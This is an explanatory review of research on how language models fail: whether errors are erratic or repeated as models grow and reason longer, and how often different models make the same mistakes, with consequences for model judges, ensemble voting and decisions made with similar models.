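In a study from a summer 2025 fellowship programme at Anthropic, Hägele and colleagues asked how a very capable AI would fail. It might steadily pursue a goal its makers did not intend, which would appear as bias, or it might behave inconsistently, like a "hot mess", which would appear as variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family in sizes up to 32 billion parameters.

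For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used GPQA and 5,700 items from MMLU. They collected 30 answers to each question, three with each of ten sets of worked examples placed before it, so the variance includes the effect of changing the examples as well as chance. In the main results, the Claude and OpenAI models gave a probability for every option instead of choosing one. The researchers mostly used a logarithmic version of the formula, but the squared version in the table above gave similar results.

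The researchers tested the models' coding on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The problems come with unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of the code's behaviour. Every model attempted every problem 30 times, and the researchers recorded which unit tests its code passed. They also asked the models safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. Some of these had no single correct answer, so the researchers could measure only how much the replies varied.

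If a model's code passes a unit test in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance share is the variance divided by the error, which is *p*, the test's pass rate. Across many tests, it is the average pass rate, with each test weighted by its failure rate. A high variance share therefore means that most failures are on tests the model usually passes.

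An even improvement across tests therefore raises the variance share. If a model's pass rate on every test goes from 50% to 90%, so does its variance share. The share falls only if the improvement removes the occasional failures and leaves the permanent ones.

### Longer reasoning and more erratic errors

The clearest finding, from Hägele and colleagues, is that the variance share was higher on questions where a model wrote more while reasoning, and on programming problems where it took more actions. This held in every setting and for every model. They show this and most of their other trends as lines on graphs and seldom give a figure for the size of the effect, so the direction of these trends is better established than their size.

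Harder questions usually get longer reasoning, so difficulty might explain the trend. To check, the researchers split a model's 30 answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, so a uniform change in success rates can't explain why the variance share was much higher in the longer half.

Longer reasoning may still not be the cause of the scatter. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that on many questions a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one. The scatter would then come from the questions. The study also found that when the researchers raised the amount of reasoning a model was allowed, accuracy rose and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which counts against a simple causal link. That a long answer is a warning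 sign therefore doesn't mean a model should reason less.

*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* offers another explanation for errors on long tasks: models lose track of early instructions. It proposes repeating the key instruction just before the decision to see whether the failure disappears, but reports no such test.

### Size, easy questions and hard ones

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoned about them, which they used as a measure of difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On the easiest questions, their variance share fell, so the errors that remained were more repeatable. On the hardest questions, the variance share stayed level or rose, though the researchers call the rise noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate with size at every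 level, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models showed broadly similar results, except that Llama 3's variance share did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted the variance share better than model size did.

The result for easy questions fits the idea that stronger models make fewer but more repeatable errors. But label errors would also push the variance share towards zero as a model's real errors disappear, because they look like repeatable errors. Hägele and colleagues assumed for simplicity that there were no wrong labels, so their figures don't show how much of the trend would remain after an audit like the ones in the previous section.

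They also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by stepping downhill. The models learned from 20,000 recorded paths. Each model was then tested from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps from each. The bias was how far the average end point lay from the true minimum, and the variance was how widely the end points were scattered. Both were smaller in larger models, but bias fell much faster with size, so variance made up more of the remaining error. If stronger models' errors were becoming more systematic, bias should have made up more of it instead.

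However, this experiment provides little evidence about whether models repeat the same error from the same starting point. The models always took the most probable next digit, so each starting point could produce only one path. The variance came from differences between starting points. The smallest models also soon lost the correct path and stopped making progress, which reduced their variance without making their errors more systematic.

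### The dispute over the study

In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected to the statement in the paper's abstract that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". He argued that in most of the experiments, the share of error due to variance stayed the same or fell as models grew. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five groups of questions. He also thought the word "incoherence" was misleading, because a model with a tiny variance and a far tinier bias would count as highly incoherent even though it would hardly ever fail.

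Sohl-Dickstein, the study's senior author, replied that incoherence clearly rose in two of the three main comparisons of size or intelligence. One was the experiment with the downhill procedure. The other was a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, so it measured opinions rather than errors. The third comparison, the only one that measured the errors of actual language models, had a mixed result.

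The two sides disagree less about the facts than the exchange suggests. In Sohl-Dickstein's own reading, greater intelligence "does not consistently reduce" the incoherence of errors on a fixed task. In the revised summary on Anthropic's website, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship "inconsistent". Someone replying to RobertM from the paper's side agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise term for what they had measured.

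The broader conclusion about how a superintelligent AI would fail has much weaker support. The study measured bias only on tasks with a defined target, such as a correct option or a set of unit tests, and it tested models from the summer of 2025. These limits matter little for the narrower question of whether a given model repeats its mistakes on a test, but the answer may not hold for today's much stronger models.

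### Wrong answers that match

Althoubi measured repetition differently, by looking only at a model's wrong answers and asking how often two of them are the same. If a model gives *n* wrong answers to a question, and *nₐ* of them are the particular wrong answer *a*, the collision index is

C = sum over all wrong answers of *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) ÷ *n*(*n* − 1)

One measure of whether a model repeats the same mistake is the chance that two of its wrong answers to a question, picked at random, will match. If three of five wrong answers are "12" and two are "15", that chance is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (5 × 4), or 0.4.

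Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of reasoning first. Althoubi compared the two modes in models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, taking eight answers to each question. This is a much cleaner comparison than one between two different models, because the training, parameters and questions are identical. The table gives the average collision index, as a percentage, over the questions that the model answered wrongly at least twice.

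| Test | 8B, no reasoning | 8B, reasoning | 32B, no reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 22% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 65% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60% | 75% | 59% | 77% |

With reasoning on, the models made far fewer errors, but their wrong answers matched more often in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model erred at least twice on 117 questions without reasoning and on only 25 with it. Those 25 might be questions with one tempting wrong answer, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions where both modes had erred at least twice. Reasoning still increased the matches in all nine comparisons with enough questions. The direction is very consistent, although many of the individual differences are uncertain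 and the comparisons cover only two models.

In the same table, the larger model's wrong answers without reasoning matched slightly less often than the smaller model's on all five tests. With reasoning, they matched less often on three tests and more often on two. The comparison is rough because the two models err on different questions, but it gives no sign that adding parameters by itself makes wrong answers more alike.

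Althoubi expected the extra repetition to make voting less useful, but found that it hardly did. Although reasoning made errors harder to outvote, it left far fewer questions on which a vote could go wrong. Across the models and tests in the table, the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right averaged 36.9% without reasoning and 13.6% with it. On MATH-500, voting among eight answers removed about a quarter of the remaining errors both for models that reason and for models that don't.

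Other evidence does link repetition to size. Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Too Consistent to Detect* that errors a model repeats with the same meaning in every sample are as frequent or more frequent in larger models. If total errors fall as models grow, these errors make up a growing share of the total. As with MMLU, some of them may be correct answers marked wrong because the official answer is wrong.

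Errors that a model repeats are also harder to catch. Many error detectors sample several answers to the same question and flag an error if the answers differ in meaning. According to Althoubi's account, Tan and colleagues sampled fifteen answers per question and scored how well one such detector told errors from correct answers, with 0.5 equal to guessing. It scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on errors that stayed the same.

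### Two measures that answer other questions

Two other papers from 2026 appear to disagree on this question. One reports that failures are systematic, and the other that the erratic part of the error grows with model size. Neither measured how often a model repeats a wrong answer.

Lin and Huang (2026), in *Where Larger Models Excel*, used an AI judge to classify each failed attempt by the stage where the reasoning first went wrong. The five stages were reading the question, understanding it, turning it into a formal problem, carrying out the steps, and writing the answer. Their error dispersion index measures how evenly a model's failures on a question are spread across these stages. It is the entropy of the stages divided by its highest possible value, so it is 0 if every failure starts at the same stage and 1 if failures are spread evenly over all five. Nine failures at one stage and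 one at another give about 0.2.

The averages for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B ranged from 0.05 in programming to 0.27 in mathematics. Lin and Huang conclude that the failures are not random, since every average is below 0.4. That threshold is lenient, because a model whose failures were split equally between two stages would score 0.43. Most of the results are well below that, so the failures on a given question tend to start at one stage. However, two attempts can go wrong at the same stage and still end in different answers.

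Lin and Huang calculated the index only for the smaller model in each pair, and only on questions where the larger model's success rate was at least 60 percentage points higher. Their results therefore don't show whether a larger model's failures are more or less concentrated. If anything, they show that greater size can remove consistent failures, because the larger model usually succeeds on these questions.

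Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared models with a stronger reference model. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For each token, Chakrabarti took the difference between the logarithms of the tested model's probability and the reference model's probability. The average of this difference over possible tokens plays the role of bias, and its spread plays the role of variance.

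For Qwen3 models writing biographies, with Qwen3-32B as the reference, both the average gap and the spread shrank as the tested model grew. The average gap shrank faster, so the spread's share of the squared difference rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. Larger models were closer to the reference overall but on rare occasions differed from it more.

This calculation measures the spread over the tokens a model might choose at one point in one text, not over finished answers from repeated runs. The reference model can also be wrong. So the result resembles the finding that bias falls faster than variance as models get larger, but can't confirm it.

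Chakrabarti also found that, within a single response, a claim is more likely to be unsupported if the one before it was. The risk was 1.08 times as high after an unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest Qwen3 model, and 1.71 times as high in the 8-billion-parameter model. Part of the increase in this ratio reflects a lower starting risk. Even after a supported claim, the smallest model's next claim was unsupported 74% of the time, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.35. At 8 billion parameters, that rate was 29%. But the difference between the two risks also grew, from about 6 percentage points to about 21. Larger models start fewer runs of unsupported claims, but each unsupported claim raises the risk of another by more.

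### When the remaining errors are more repeatable

Hägele and colleagues link longer reasoning to more erratic errors, while Althoubi finds more repetition of the same errors with reasoning than without it. These findings can be compatible, because the studies make different comparisons and use measures that can rise together. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, getting it right four times and giving each of three wrong answers twice. After an improvement, it is right seven times and gives the same wrong answer the other three times. The variance share rises from 60% to 70% because the model is now usually right, and the collision index rises from 0.2 to 1 because all its wrong answers are now identical. Errors are harder to reproduce by asking again, but they are more alike when they occur. Choosing the most common of ten answers would usually remove them.

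"Fewer but more repeatable" is therefore best supported when it describes only wrong answers and the improvement comes from letting a model reason. The evidence for larger models is mixed. Tan and colleagues found persistent identical errors, and results on easy MMLU questions also support the claim. Results on the hard questions do not, and Qwen3's wrong answers without reasoning became slightly less alike as model size increased. GPT-5.6-Sol got some physics questions wrong in the same way four times out of four. Single cases like this show that frontier models still make repeatable errors, but not that such errors are a growing share.

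The claim that stronger models repeat the same mistakes is weakest for long tasks, in which a model writes a lot or takes many actions, because the remaining errors are more often ones that a second attempt might avoid. In principle, averaging several attempts can reduce such errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias did not change. But an agent that has already deleted a file or sent a payment usually can't undo the action and make more attempts to average.

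## Whether different strong models make the same mistakes

Asking a model again can't correct a mistake it makes every time, so it makes sense to ask a different model. Some people put a question to two or three assistants and trust the answer the assistants agree on, and developers often have one company's model grade another's work. A second model helps only if it fails on different questions, or at least gives a different wrong answer.

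If two models err independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong on 1% of questions. Real models are both wrong more often than independence would predict, and when they are, they choose the same wrong answer more often than if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. It is harder to establish whether this gets worse as models improve, partly because the usual measures of shared error each miss different things.

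### Measuring shared errors

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 four-option questions and get 900 right. Of the 100 questions each model gets wrong, 40 are the same, and on 30 of those they pick the same wrong option.

The simplest measure is how often the two models' answers match when both are wrong, which here is 30 times out of 40, or 75%. If the models spread their wrong answers evenly over the three wrong options, the figure would be 33%. This measure ignores how often the models fail together. If both had been wrong on only four questions and had given the same answer on three of them, the figure would still be 75%, even though checking one model against the other would expose nearly every error. The 33% chance level is also doubtful, because one wrong option is usually more tempting than the others.

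Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, measures whether two models fail on the same questions. It starts from the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, which is 88% in the example (840 and 40 out of 1,000). Two accurate models will often both be right by luck, so the formula subtracts the level that independent errors would produce:

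expected = accuracy₁ × accuracy₂ + error₁ × error₂

error consistency = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

The expected level is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so the error consistency is 0.06 ÷ 0.18, or 0.33. A score of 0 means the errors overlap as much as independent errors would, and 1 means both models fail on exactly the same questions. The score doesn't depend on which wrong answers the models give, so two models that missed the same 100 questions would score 1 even if they gave different answers to every one of them.

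Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) to fix this. CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for an option and add up the products over all the options. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, and its average over all questions is the observed agreement. The expected agreement is

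expected = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × u

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and u is the chance that two evenly spread wrong answers match (one third with four options). The last step is the same as for error consistency. If both models in the example are certain of every answer, the observed agreement is 0.87, the expected agreement is 0.813 and CAPA is 0.30.

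CAPA distinguishes between different wrong answers, but it counts uncertainty as disagreement. If two models both give 50% to each of two options, their measured agreement on that question is only 0.5, even though their probabilities are identical. CAPA also still assumes that wrong answers made by chance are spread evenly across the options, so a single tempting wrong option makes any two models look similar.

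Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, take the chance level from other models instead. They had 38 models answer the questions of ten benchmarks five times each. For every pair of models, they counted the comparisons in which both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of those in which at least one was wrong. In the example, that is 30 out of 160, or 18.8%. The expected share is

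expected = e₁e₂ ÷ (e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂) × h

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates. The number h is how often two wrong answers to the same question match among the remaining 36 models, averaged over the questions. If h is 0.7, the expected share is 3.7%, and the corrected score, calculated as before, is 0.16. With evenly spread wrong answers, h would be one third and the score 0.17.

Allowing for tempting options hardly changes this example, because most of the excess comes from how often the two models fail on the same questions. The formula still treats those failures as independent, so it doesn't correct for questions that are hard for everyone. It can also correct too much, because if all 38 models share a misconception, h rises and the formula treats their agreement as chance. That is reasonable for choosing between pairs of models, but it understates the problem for a user who wants to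 know how often a second opinion will be wrong in the same way.

### Agreement among hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied the simplest measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, to two public leaderboards. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had published the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The HELM leaderboard had the answers of 71 models to the MMLU questions. When both models were wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, compared with 13% expected by chance, and 60% of the time on HELM, compared with 33%. Agreement was above chance for every pair on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

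Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression to find out which pairs agree most. On HELM, each standard deviation of accuracy in either model added about 5.5 percentage points to the agreement, and the combination of two accurate models added a further 2.6. On Hugging Face, the corresponding figures were about 1.4 and 2.3 points. The coefficients give these predictions for two models from different companies:

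| Accuracy of the two models | Agreement when both wrong, Hugging Face | Agreement when both wrong, HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Both one standard deviation below average | 39% | 52% |
| Both average | 40% | 60% |
| Both one standard deviation above average | 45% | 74% |
| One above, one below | 38% | 58% |

The rise is steep on HELM and slight on Hugging Face, where a shared base architecture mattered more (7.6 points). Kim and colleagues describe larger models as having highly correlated errors. With accuracy held fixed, however, size added only about 0.1 points per standard deviation on Hugging Face.

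The result also depends on the measure. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues repeat the regression using the agreement rate on questions that at least one of the two models got wrong. On Hugging Face, the separate effect of each model's accuracy disappears and only the combined effect remains. Two weak models agree as much as two strong ones, while a weak and a strong model agree less. This rate tends to fall as models improve, because two accurate models have few joint errors, so the equal rates for weak and strong pairs may hide some convergence. On HELM, pairs of accurate models still agree more.

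Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They divided 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. On both MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, errors were more similar among the more accurate models. The trend also appeared within individual subjects.

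The two studies share a leaderboard and rely heavily on related tests, so they are less independent than they look. All the models they tested are long out of date. But the agreement is well above chance, and it appears between models from companies with no known connection.

### Whether the questions explain the agreement

Strong models get the easy questions right. The questions they still miss are hard, built around a trick, or mislabelled. A trick question may have only one wrong answer that a competent reader would choose. Two strong models' wrong answers could therefore match more often simply because of which questions they miss.

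A hypothetical test shows how large this effect could be. It has 80 ordinary questions, on which two wrong answers match a third of the time, and 20 trick questions, on which they match 90% of the time. Two weak models each err on 40% of both kinds, independently of each other. They are both wrong on about 13 ordinary questions and 3 trick ones, and their wrong answers match 45% of the time. Two strong models, also independently, each err on 5% of the ordinary questions and still on 40% of the trick ones. Nearly all their joint errors are on trick questions, so their wrong answers match 87% of the time. That is almost double the rate for the weak models, even though the match rate for each kind of question is the same.

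Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained their trend. They sorted the questions by how many models had answered them correctly and found that CAPA was roughly the same at every level of difficulty, with a slight rise on the hardest. That counts against the idea that hard questions automatically make models look alike. But their averages pool weak and strong models, so they don't show that strong models are still more alike on equally hard questions. Sorting by difficulty also doesn't separate questions that have a tempting wrong answer from those that don't. In the invented test, both kinds are equally hard for the weak models.

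A study of numerical estimates is relevant to the concern about mislabelled items. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 529 Fermi problems to 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Fermi problems ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. They collected about 350 answers from each model to each problem and measured errors in powers of ten. The average errors of two models on the same problem correlated at 0.83.

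Part of the correlation between the models' errors arose because every model skewed its estimates towards about a million, overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend and limited the influence of extreme quantities, the correlation was still between 0.60 and 0.69. They also audited the official answers and flagged 5.5% as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%, so wrong official answers were not the main cause.

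This is good evidence for these models, which were off by a factor of more than 100 on 30% to 63% of the questions. It can't be extended to much stronger models, because label errors make up a larger share of their recorded mistakes.

The objection therefore doesn't show that shared errors are unreal, but it leaves open how much of their rise with capability comes from the models and how much from the questions. The cause often matters little to someone seeking a second opinion, since a second model fooled by the same trick question won't catch the first one's mistake. It matters a great deal if the official answer is wrong, because both models may then be right.

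A better test would compare weak and strong models on the same carefully checked questions and estimate the probability of a match on each question from other models' errors on it. Tieman and Markou come close with a version of their measure for groups of five models. It counts only cases where all five are wrong, and it estimates the probability of agreement from other models' wrong answers to the same question. But they used it to compare ways of choosing a group, not to track what happens as models improve.

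### Forecasts that share an outcome

Correlations between numerical errors can also mislead. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77. Without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, the average was 0.78. Spiro concludes that asking all three models is only slightly more informative than asking one.

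But this calculation subtracts the same outcome from both forecasts, which alone makes the errors correlate. Suppose half the questions resolve "yes" and two forecasters each pick a probability at random between 0 and 1. Their forecasts are unrelated, yet their errors correlate at 0.75. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore little evidence that the models reason alike. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from a different study and should be compared with the models' figure cautiously.

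Spiro's data contain better evidence of a shared tendency, because all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Fortuna and Bertalanič largely avoided this problem when they removed the trend associated with the true value, so their lower correlation is more informative than the higher one.

### Judges that favour similar models

Developers often use one model to mark another's answers because human marking is slow and expensive. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the model it marks, it will accept those mistakes as correct.

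Kim and colleagues measured this by using a strong model as the judge and treating its answers as the answer key. Another model then gains a mark whenever it gives the same wrong answer as the judge, and loses one whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A judge that is weaker than some of the models it scores therefore makes the difference between weak and strong models look smaller than it is.

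In a more realistic setup, Goel and colleagues had models give free-text answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without the list of options. Nine judges then marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the official answer. The researchers used the multiple-choice versions to measure each model's accuracy and its CAPA with the judge. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions, with 51% against 41%.

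Across the nine judges, the correlation between a model's marks and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Much of that reflects quality, because better models resemble a good judge more closely and also deserve better marks. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65, and similarity generally had more influence on the smaller judges. These correlations are still substantial, so choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee fair marks.

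Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers supplied by smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. After they allowed for the models' difference in accuracy, the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.35.

### Voting across models

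Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, divides a model's error into a common part and an individual part. A common error affects every model at once, while individual errors occur independently. If *c* is the chance of a common error and *i* is the chance of an individual error on the remaining questions, one model's error rate is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *i*

With three models, the chance that all of them are wrong is

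*c* + (1 − *c*) × *i*³

The table keeps the common error at 1% while the individual error falls.

| Individual error | Each model's error | At least two of three wrong | All three wrong | Chance that a second model is wrong when the first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 9.9% | 3.3% | 1.07% | 18% |
| 3% | 4.0% | 1.3% | 1.00% | 27% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.00% | 51% |

The error rate of each of the three models falls from about 10% to 2%, but the chance that all three are wrong hardly changes. When the error rate is about 10%, using the answer that at least two models agree on avoids at least two thirds of a single model's errors. At 2%, it avoids about half, and when one model is wrong, a second is also wrong about half the time.

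These results depend on the common error staying at 1%. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm and applies the idea to professional liability, makes the weaker assumption that common error is a growing share of total error. He cites Kim and Goel in support, but they measured how similar the models' errors are, not how often all the models fail together. If the common error fell from 1% to 0.2% and the individual error fell from 9% to 1%, the common share of each model's error would rise from 10% to 17%, but all three models would be wrong together only about a fifth as often.

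*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini alone was right on 90.5%. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because a question that only one model misses counts as full agreement.

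A majority vote among the 15 models was more accurate than 11 of them. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is true for someone who already knew that Gemini was the best model. The models' average accuracy was only about 75%, and an equal vote lets many weaker models overrule a few strong ones. Even so, if 15 models with that average accuracy had erred independently, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The vote fell far short of that because the models shared errors.

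The Fermi study had a similar result. Combining five different models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with single-model teams, but none of the 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than the best single-model team. Discussion didn't help much either. When copies of the same model read one another's estimates and revised their own, the spread of estimates within a team fell by 93%, but their shared error stayed almost the same.

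Choosing models for their differences works slightly better than choosing them at random. Tieman and Markou used a compression program to estimate those differences from answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Compression shortens text by using its repeated patterns, so two texts with a similar structure compress better together than apart. To remove the effects of length and of the particular characters used, they compared each result with one for shuffled versions of the same answers. Pairs of models with less structure in common gave fewer matching wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even with accuracy and similarity of meaning held fixed. The link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22.

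They then formed teams of five and accepted any answer that at least three members gave. The 200 most varied teams gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 for other teams of equal accuracy. The varied teams thus avoided about one wrong answer in ten, and choosing them didn't require any questions with known answers. When four members had to agree, the varied teams left more questions unanswered and were no more reliable on those they answered.

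### How often strong models still disagree

Models with similar scores can disagree often, even if their errors overlap more than chance would predict. The two models in the first example have the same accuracy and an error consistency well above zero, but they give different answers to 130 of the 1,000 questions. At least one of them is wrong on 160 questions, so comparing their answers would reveal an error on 130 of those and miss the 30 where both give the same wrong answer.

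The measured results also show models disagreeing. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two accurate models on HELM give different wrong answers on about a quarter of the questions that both miss, and they also disagree whenever only one is wrong. In Tieman and Markou's ordinary teams of five, no answer got three votes on about 16% of questions. Bauer cites a 2025 study by Gorecki and Hardt, who tested 50 models on six prediction tasks and concluded that the models were similar but that it was rare for all of them to systematically exclude the same people.

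On 67% of the Colombian test's questions, some models were right and others wrong, and all 15 were wrong on only five questions. But the models' accuracy ranged from 58% to 91%, so they were bound to disagree often. At least one of the other 14 models was right on about 24 of the 29 questions that Gemini missed. This is weak evidence that they knew things Gemini didn't, because if all 14 had guessed at random, at least one would almost always have been right. When Manrique and colleagues grouped the models by how often they chose the same options, the four strongest formed a tight cluster.

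Strong models therefore disagree often enough for their disagreement to serve as a warning, though it doesn't show which model is right. In research that uses a model to label data, the choice of model can also change the results. Agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models erred independently. The leading models cluster tightly, which suggests that agreement among them, which people are most inclined to trust, may be the weakest evidence.

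### When many organisations use similar models

Shared errors can have larger effects when many organisations make decisions with similar models. Kim and colleagues had 20 models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to score applicants for the same job description, about 20% of applicants got no interview. That share would have been 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random, and 75% if they had all used the same model, because every firm would have interviewed the same quarter.

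A high rate of exclusion doesn't by itself show that the models were wrong, because twenty firms that judged every CV perfectly would also interview the same quarter of applicants. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a second simulation with 15 firms, which could each hire one person, and 30 applicants whose suitability people had rated. Among the arrangements with AI models, the best applicants were least likely to find jobs when all firms used the same model. These applicants did best when each firm used a recent model from one of several companies, although these models agreed with each other more than randomly selected models would. In this case, the greater accuracy of newer models outweighed the loss of variety.

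Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked for a similar effect in trading. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed each model's usual response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They then correlated what remained of the models' trades. If ρ is the average correlation and σ² is the variance of one model's remaining behaviour, the variance of the average over *N* models is

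(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ *N* + ρσ²

Adding more models removes only part of the variance. In this experiment, one model's variance was 0.021, and 0.010 of that, about half, would remain however many models were added. The correlation was higher between more capable models, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability by MMLU-Pro or by users' ratings. A shared developer made no significant difference. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so the trend is less certain than it would be if no two pairs shared a model. The remaining behaviour isn't necessarily error, because it includes reasonable reactions to trends and analysts' opinions.

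Ross and colleagues then simulated a market with one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As models replaced more of the traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The result reversed when every model received eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average distance between the price and the true value rose to five to seven times the baseline.

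The simulations show that similar behaviour can steady a market when the information is good and destabilise it when it is bad. They don't test whether different companies' models fail together, because each simulated market used only one model. They also don't establish that a more capable model makes a market riskier, because they covered only three models and gave all of them the same false claims.

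### Why different models might err alike

Researchers usually attribute shared mistakes to shared training data. Developers all train on large parts of the public internet, so a common misconception there could end up in every model. Spiro found that people's forecasting errors on Metaculus before the release of ChatGPT varied across topics in much the same way as the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may therefore have learned mistakes that people were already making. But the comparison covers only five topics, so the correlation could be chance.

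Distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, could pass on errors more directly. Bauer cites a 2026 audit by Kuai and colleagues of 18 models from six families. The audit attributes hidden dependencies between models to shared data, distillation and similar post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Kim and colleagues found two models on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. They knew of no public statement that the two were directly related. Agreement that high strongly suggests some connection, but it could be a shared base model rather than distillation.

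The evidence that post-training makes models' mistakes more similar is somewhat more direct. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, than among raw models. In one comparison, the raw version of Falcon3 7B had CAPA scores of 0.04 and 0.02 with two models of similar accuracy from other developers. The instruction-tuned versions scored 0.17 and 0.16. This may be because developers used similar example requests and answers, though Goel and colleagues did not test this.

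Goel and colleagues also compared models with different architectures. Falcon3 Mamba doesn't use the transformer design that most language models use, and its instruction-tuned version scored only 0.07 and 0.06 with the same two outside models. They still conclude that a new architecture may not be enough to make models diverse, partly because the two Falcon models resembled each other despite their different designs. The results suggest that architecture has some effect, but a handful of small models is too little evidence to tell how much.

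A common origin doesn't seem to explain most of the agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Pairs that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time when both were wrong, three times the chance level. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not tell models of the same family from unrelated ones by how closely their errors matched. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Good models may learn much the same things and find the same questions difficult, whoever made them.

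None of these studies isolates a cause. To do that, researchers would have to train models that differ only in their data, post-training or architecture, and compare their errors. Even testing whether similarity itself does harm would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues call "a challenging open problem".

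## Which kinds of question the remaining errors gather in

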